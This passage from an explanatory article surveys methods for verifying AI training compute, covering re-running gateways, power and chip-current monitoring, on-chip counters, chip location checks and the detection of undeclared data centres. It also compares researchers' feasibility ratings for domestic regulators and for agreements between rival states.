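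The gateway is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect faster hardware to close that gap and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The design also requires physical monitoring of the site, so that no data can leave by another route. Even then, some information could leak in the model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the main unsolved problem.

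Pilots of related systems have begun. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building one that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* rates several parts of re-running systems, including server security and the installation of taps, as "not on track". Red-team attacks on re-running had not started. Within 18 months, the company wants to have a complete system that outsiders have tried to break.

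### Power meters and current probes

During training, chips calculate at high power, then use less while they exchange results. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could pick out this cycle from the load of serving customers. In simulations, the method used five minutes of data and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At that rate, a data centre that did no large-scale training would set off about three false alarms a day.

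The study also tested eight ways of disguising training. A day of power data was still enough to catch at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale training, that disguise required about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. The main weaknesses are that all the power data came from a model of a data centre, and that other work with a similar rhythm of power use would also set off the alarm.

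A sensor on an individual chip gives a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned the current pattern of the declared work, which was answering requests and standing idle, and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among other work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

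At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could ignore most of them, because a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. However, nobody has published a test on a cluster of that size.

The software's accuracy depends on the initial recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a kind of work that the operator has declared, the alarm can sound almost constantly, but the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software can later fail to flag hidden training. Running a known training job would reveal some of these failures, though not all.

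Power readings show when training takes place but nothing about the model's design or data. However, they aren't enough to determine the exact compute total, because the chips' utilisation is still unknown.

### Monitoring built into chips

A trustworthy counter on each chip would give an exact total by counting operations as they happened. H100s already have counters for operations, data transfers and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that engineers designed them for finding faults and an operator can access them through the firmware. Like a chip log, even an accurate count would include work that the European total leaves out.

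*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses telemetry readings to identify training. Kimpson and colleagues report that the method was 98.2 per cent accurate, but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate for the best-disguised workloads.

More secure designs would need new chips. One would spread thousands of security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design would put the AI chip and a separate monitoring processor in the same tamper-proof case. Ansari cites an estimate that such monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers began now, it would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

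Checking a chip's location is easier. A server sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would confirm that registered chips were roughly where their owner said, without revealing what they were doing.

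### Finding clusters that nobody has declared

All of these methods require access to the chips or the building, so someone has to find the cluster first. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a cluster has to be for outsiders to miss it.

Satellite images can identify data centres that draw at least about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Data centres of that size usually have large cooling plants that look out of place on a small building. An image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

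These limits are uncomfortably high for today's laws. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in just under ten months. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could also reach the European threshold in just under ten months.

Electricity records have similar limits. A power company will notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, smelter or paper mill. A load of 0.1 megawatts does not stand out among those of millions of ordinary businesses.

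Chip sales offer a separate way to trace compute. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner, but had identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

Training spread across several sites is harder to detect, so researchers propose tracking individual chips, combining records from different cloud providers, and moving chips into monitored facilities.

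### Where the feasibility ratings differ

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group the options into six largely independent layers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. They interviewed 18 experts and considered only the use of thousands of chips over several months. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms, from ready for use to speculative. The table compares their judgements.

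| Layer | Baker and colleagues (July 2025) | Ansari (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Most detailed view of a chip's work; severe security problems | Compute metering needs research and development |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips; strongest versions need new hardware | Not rated |
| Power and other sensors, combined with re-running | Can be added to existing chips; technical problems unsolved | Power monitoring ready for coarse detection; proof of training needs research and development |
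| Whistleblowers | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear | Not rated |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear | Not rated |
| National intelligence | Precedents exist; hard for third parties to check | Not rated |

Ansari disagrees with Baker and colleagues about power monitoring mainly because they assume different opponents. Ansari gives it the top rating for detecting a large electrical load, which is easy if nobody hides the load. Baker and colleagues ask whether a method would work against a state determined to cheat, and conclude that operators will probably be able to evade both chip features and external devices until research advances. Ansari also pointed out that no published study had measured false alarms in power-based detection of training. Kimpson's two papers have since provided figures, though only from one chip and from simulations.

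Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known data centres. They think inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-running computations would be enough, because inspectors could cut the power if doubts remained. Cutting the power would stop a violation but would not establish what the chips had been doing beforehand. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

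Researchers also disagree about whether to build trustworthy chips at all. Ansari favours enclosed monitoring processors for international agreements. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for agreements between rival states, urges researchers to give such chips very low priority. It points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board also disagreed about hardware verification between states. The most optimistic expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

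### Domestic regulators and rival states

Much of this literature concerns agreements between countries such as the United States and China. A domestic regulator can use simpler tools if the law gives it the right powers. It can seal its own meters onto a power supply, demand records from chip sellers and cloud providers, question engineers and punish false statements. It can also send an inspector the same day a sensor raises an alarm. For domestic use, Ansari suggests adapting the counters that chips already have, despite their weak security.

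Such a regulator could start by re-running parts of the training. A law could require developers to deposit hashes of their checkpoints throughout any large run. This would cost little, reveal no secrets, and make it much harder to invent a training transcript after a dispute began. Inspectors could then repeat a few segments on the developer's premises, using machines the inspectors controlled.

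The European Commission is in a weaker position. It could ask a developer to deposit hashes, but it would need American cooperation to seal a meter or search for a hidden cluster in the United States.

Rival states may help companies cheat, and neither side will trust the other's meters, chips or inspectors. The draft design therefore has each side check the other's equipment, as in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out the same approach and keeps zero-knowledge proofs in reserve in case they become practical. The draft's target is a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

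The two sides would also need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every error as a violation, and would deter nobody if they excused them all. The draft excludes hidden data centres as more of a political problem than a technical one, so two governments could install the whole system and still suspect each other of training models elsewhere.
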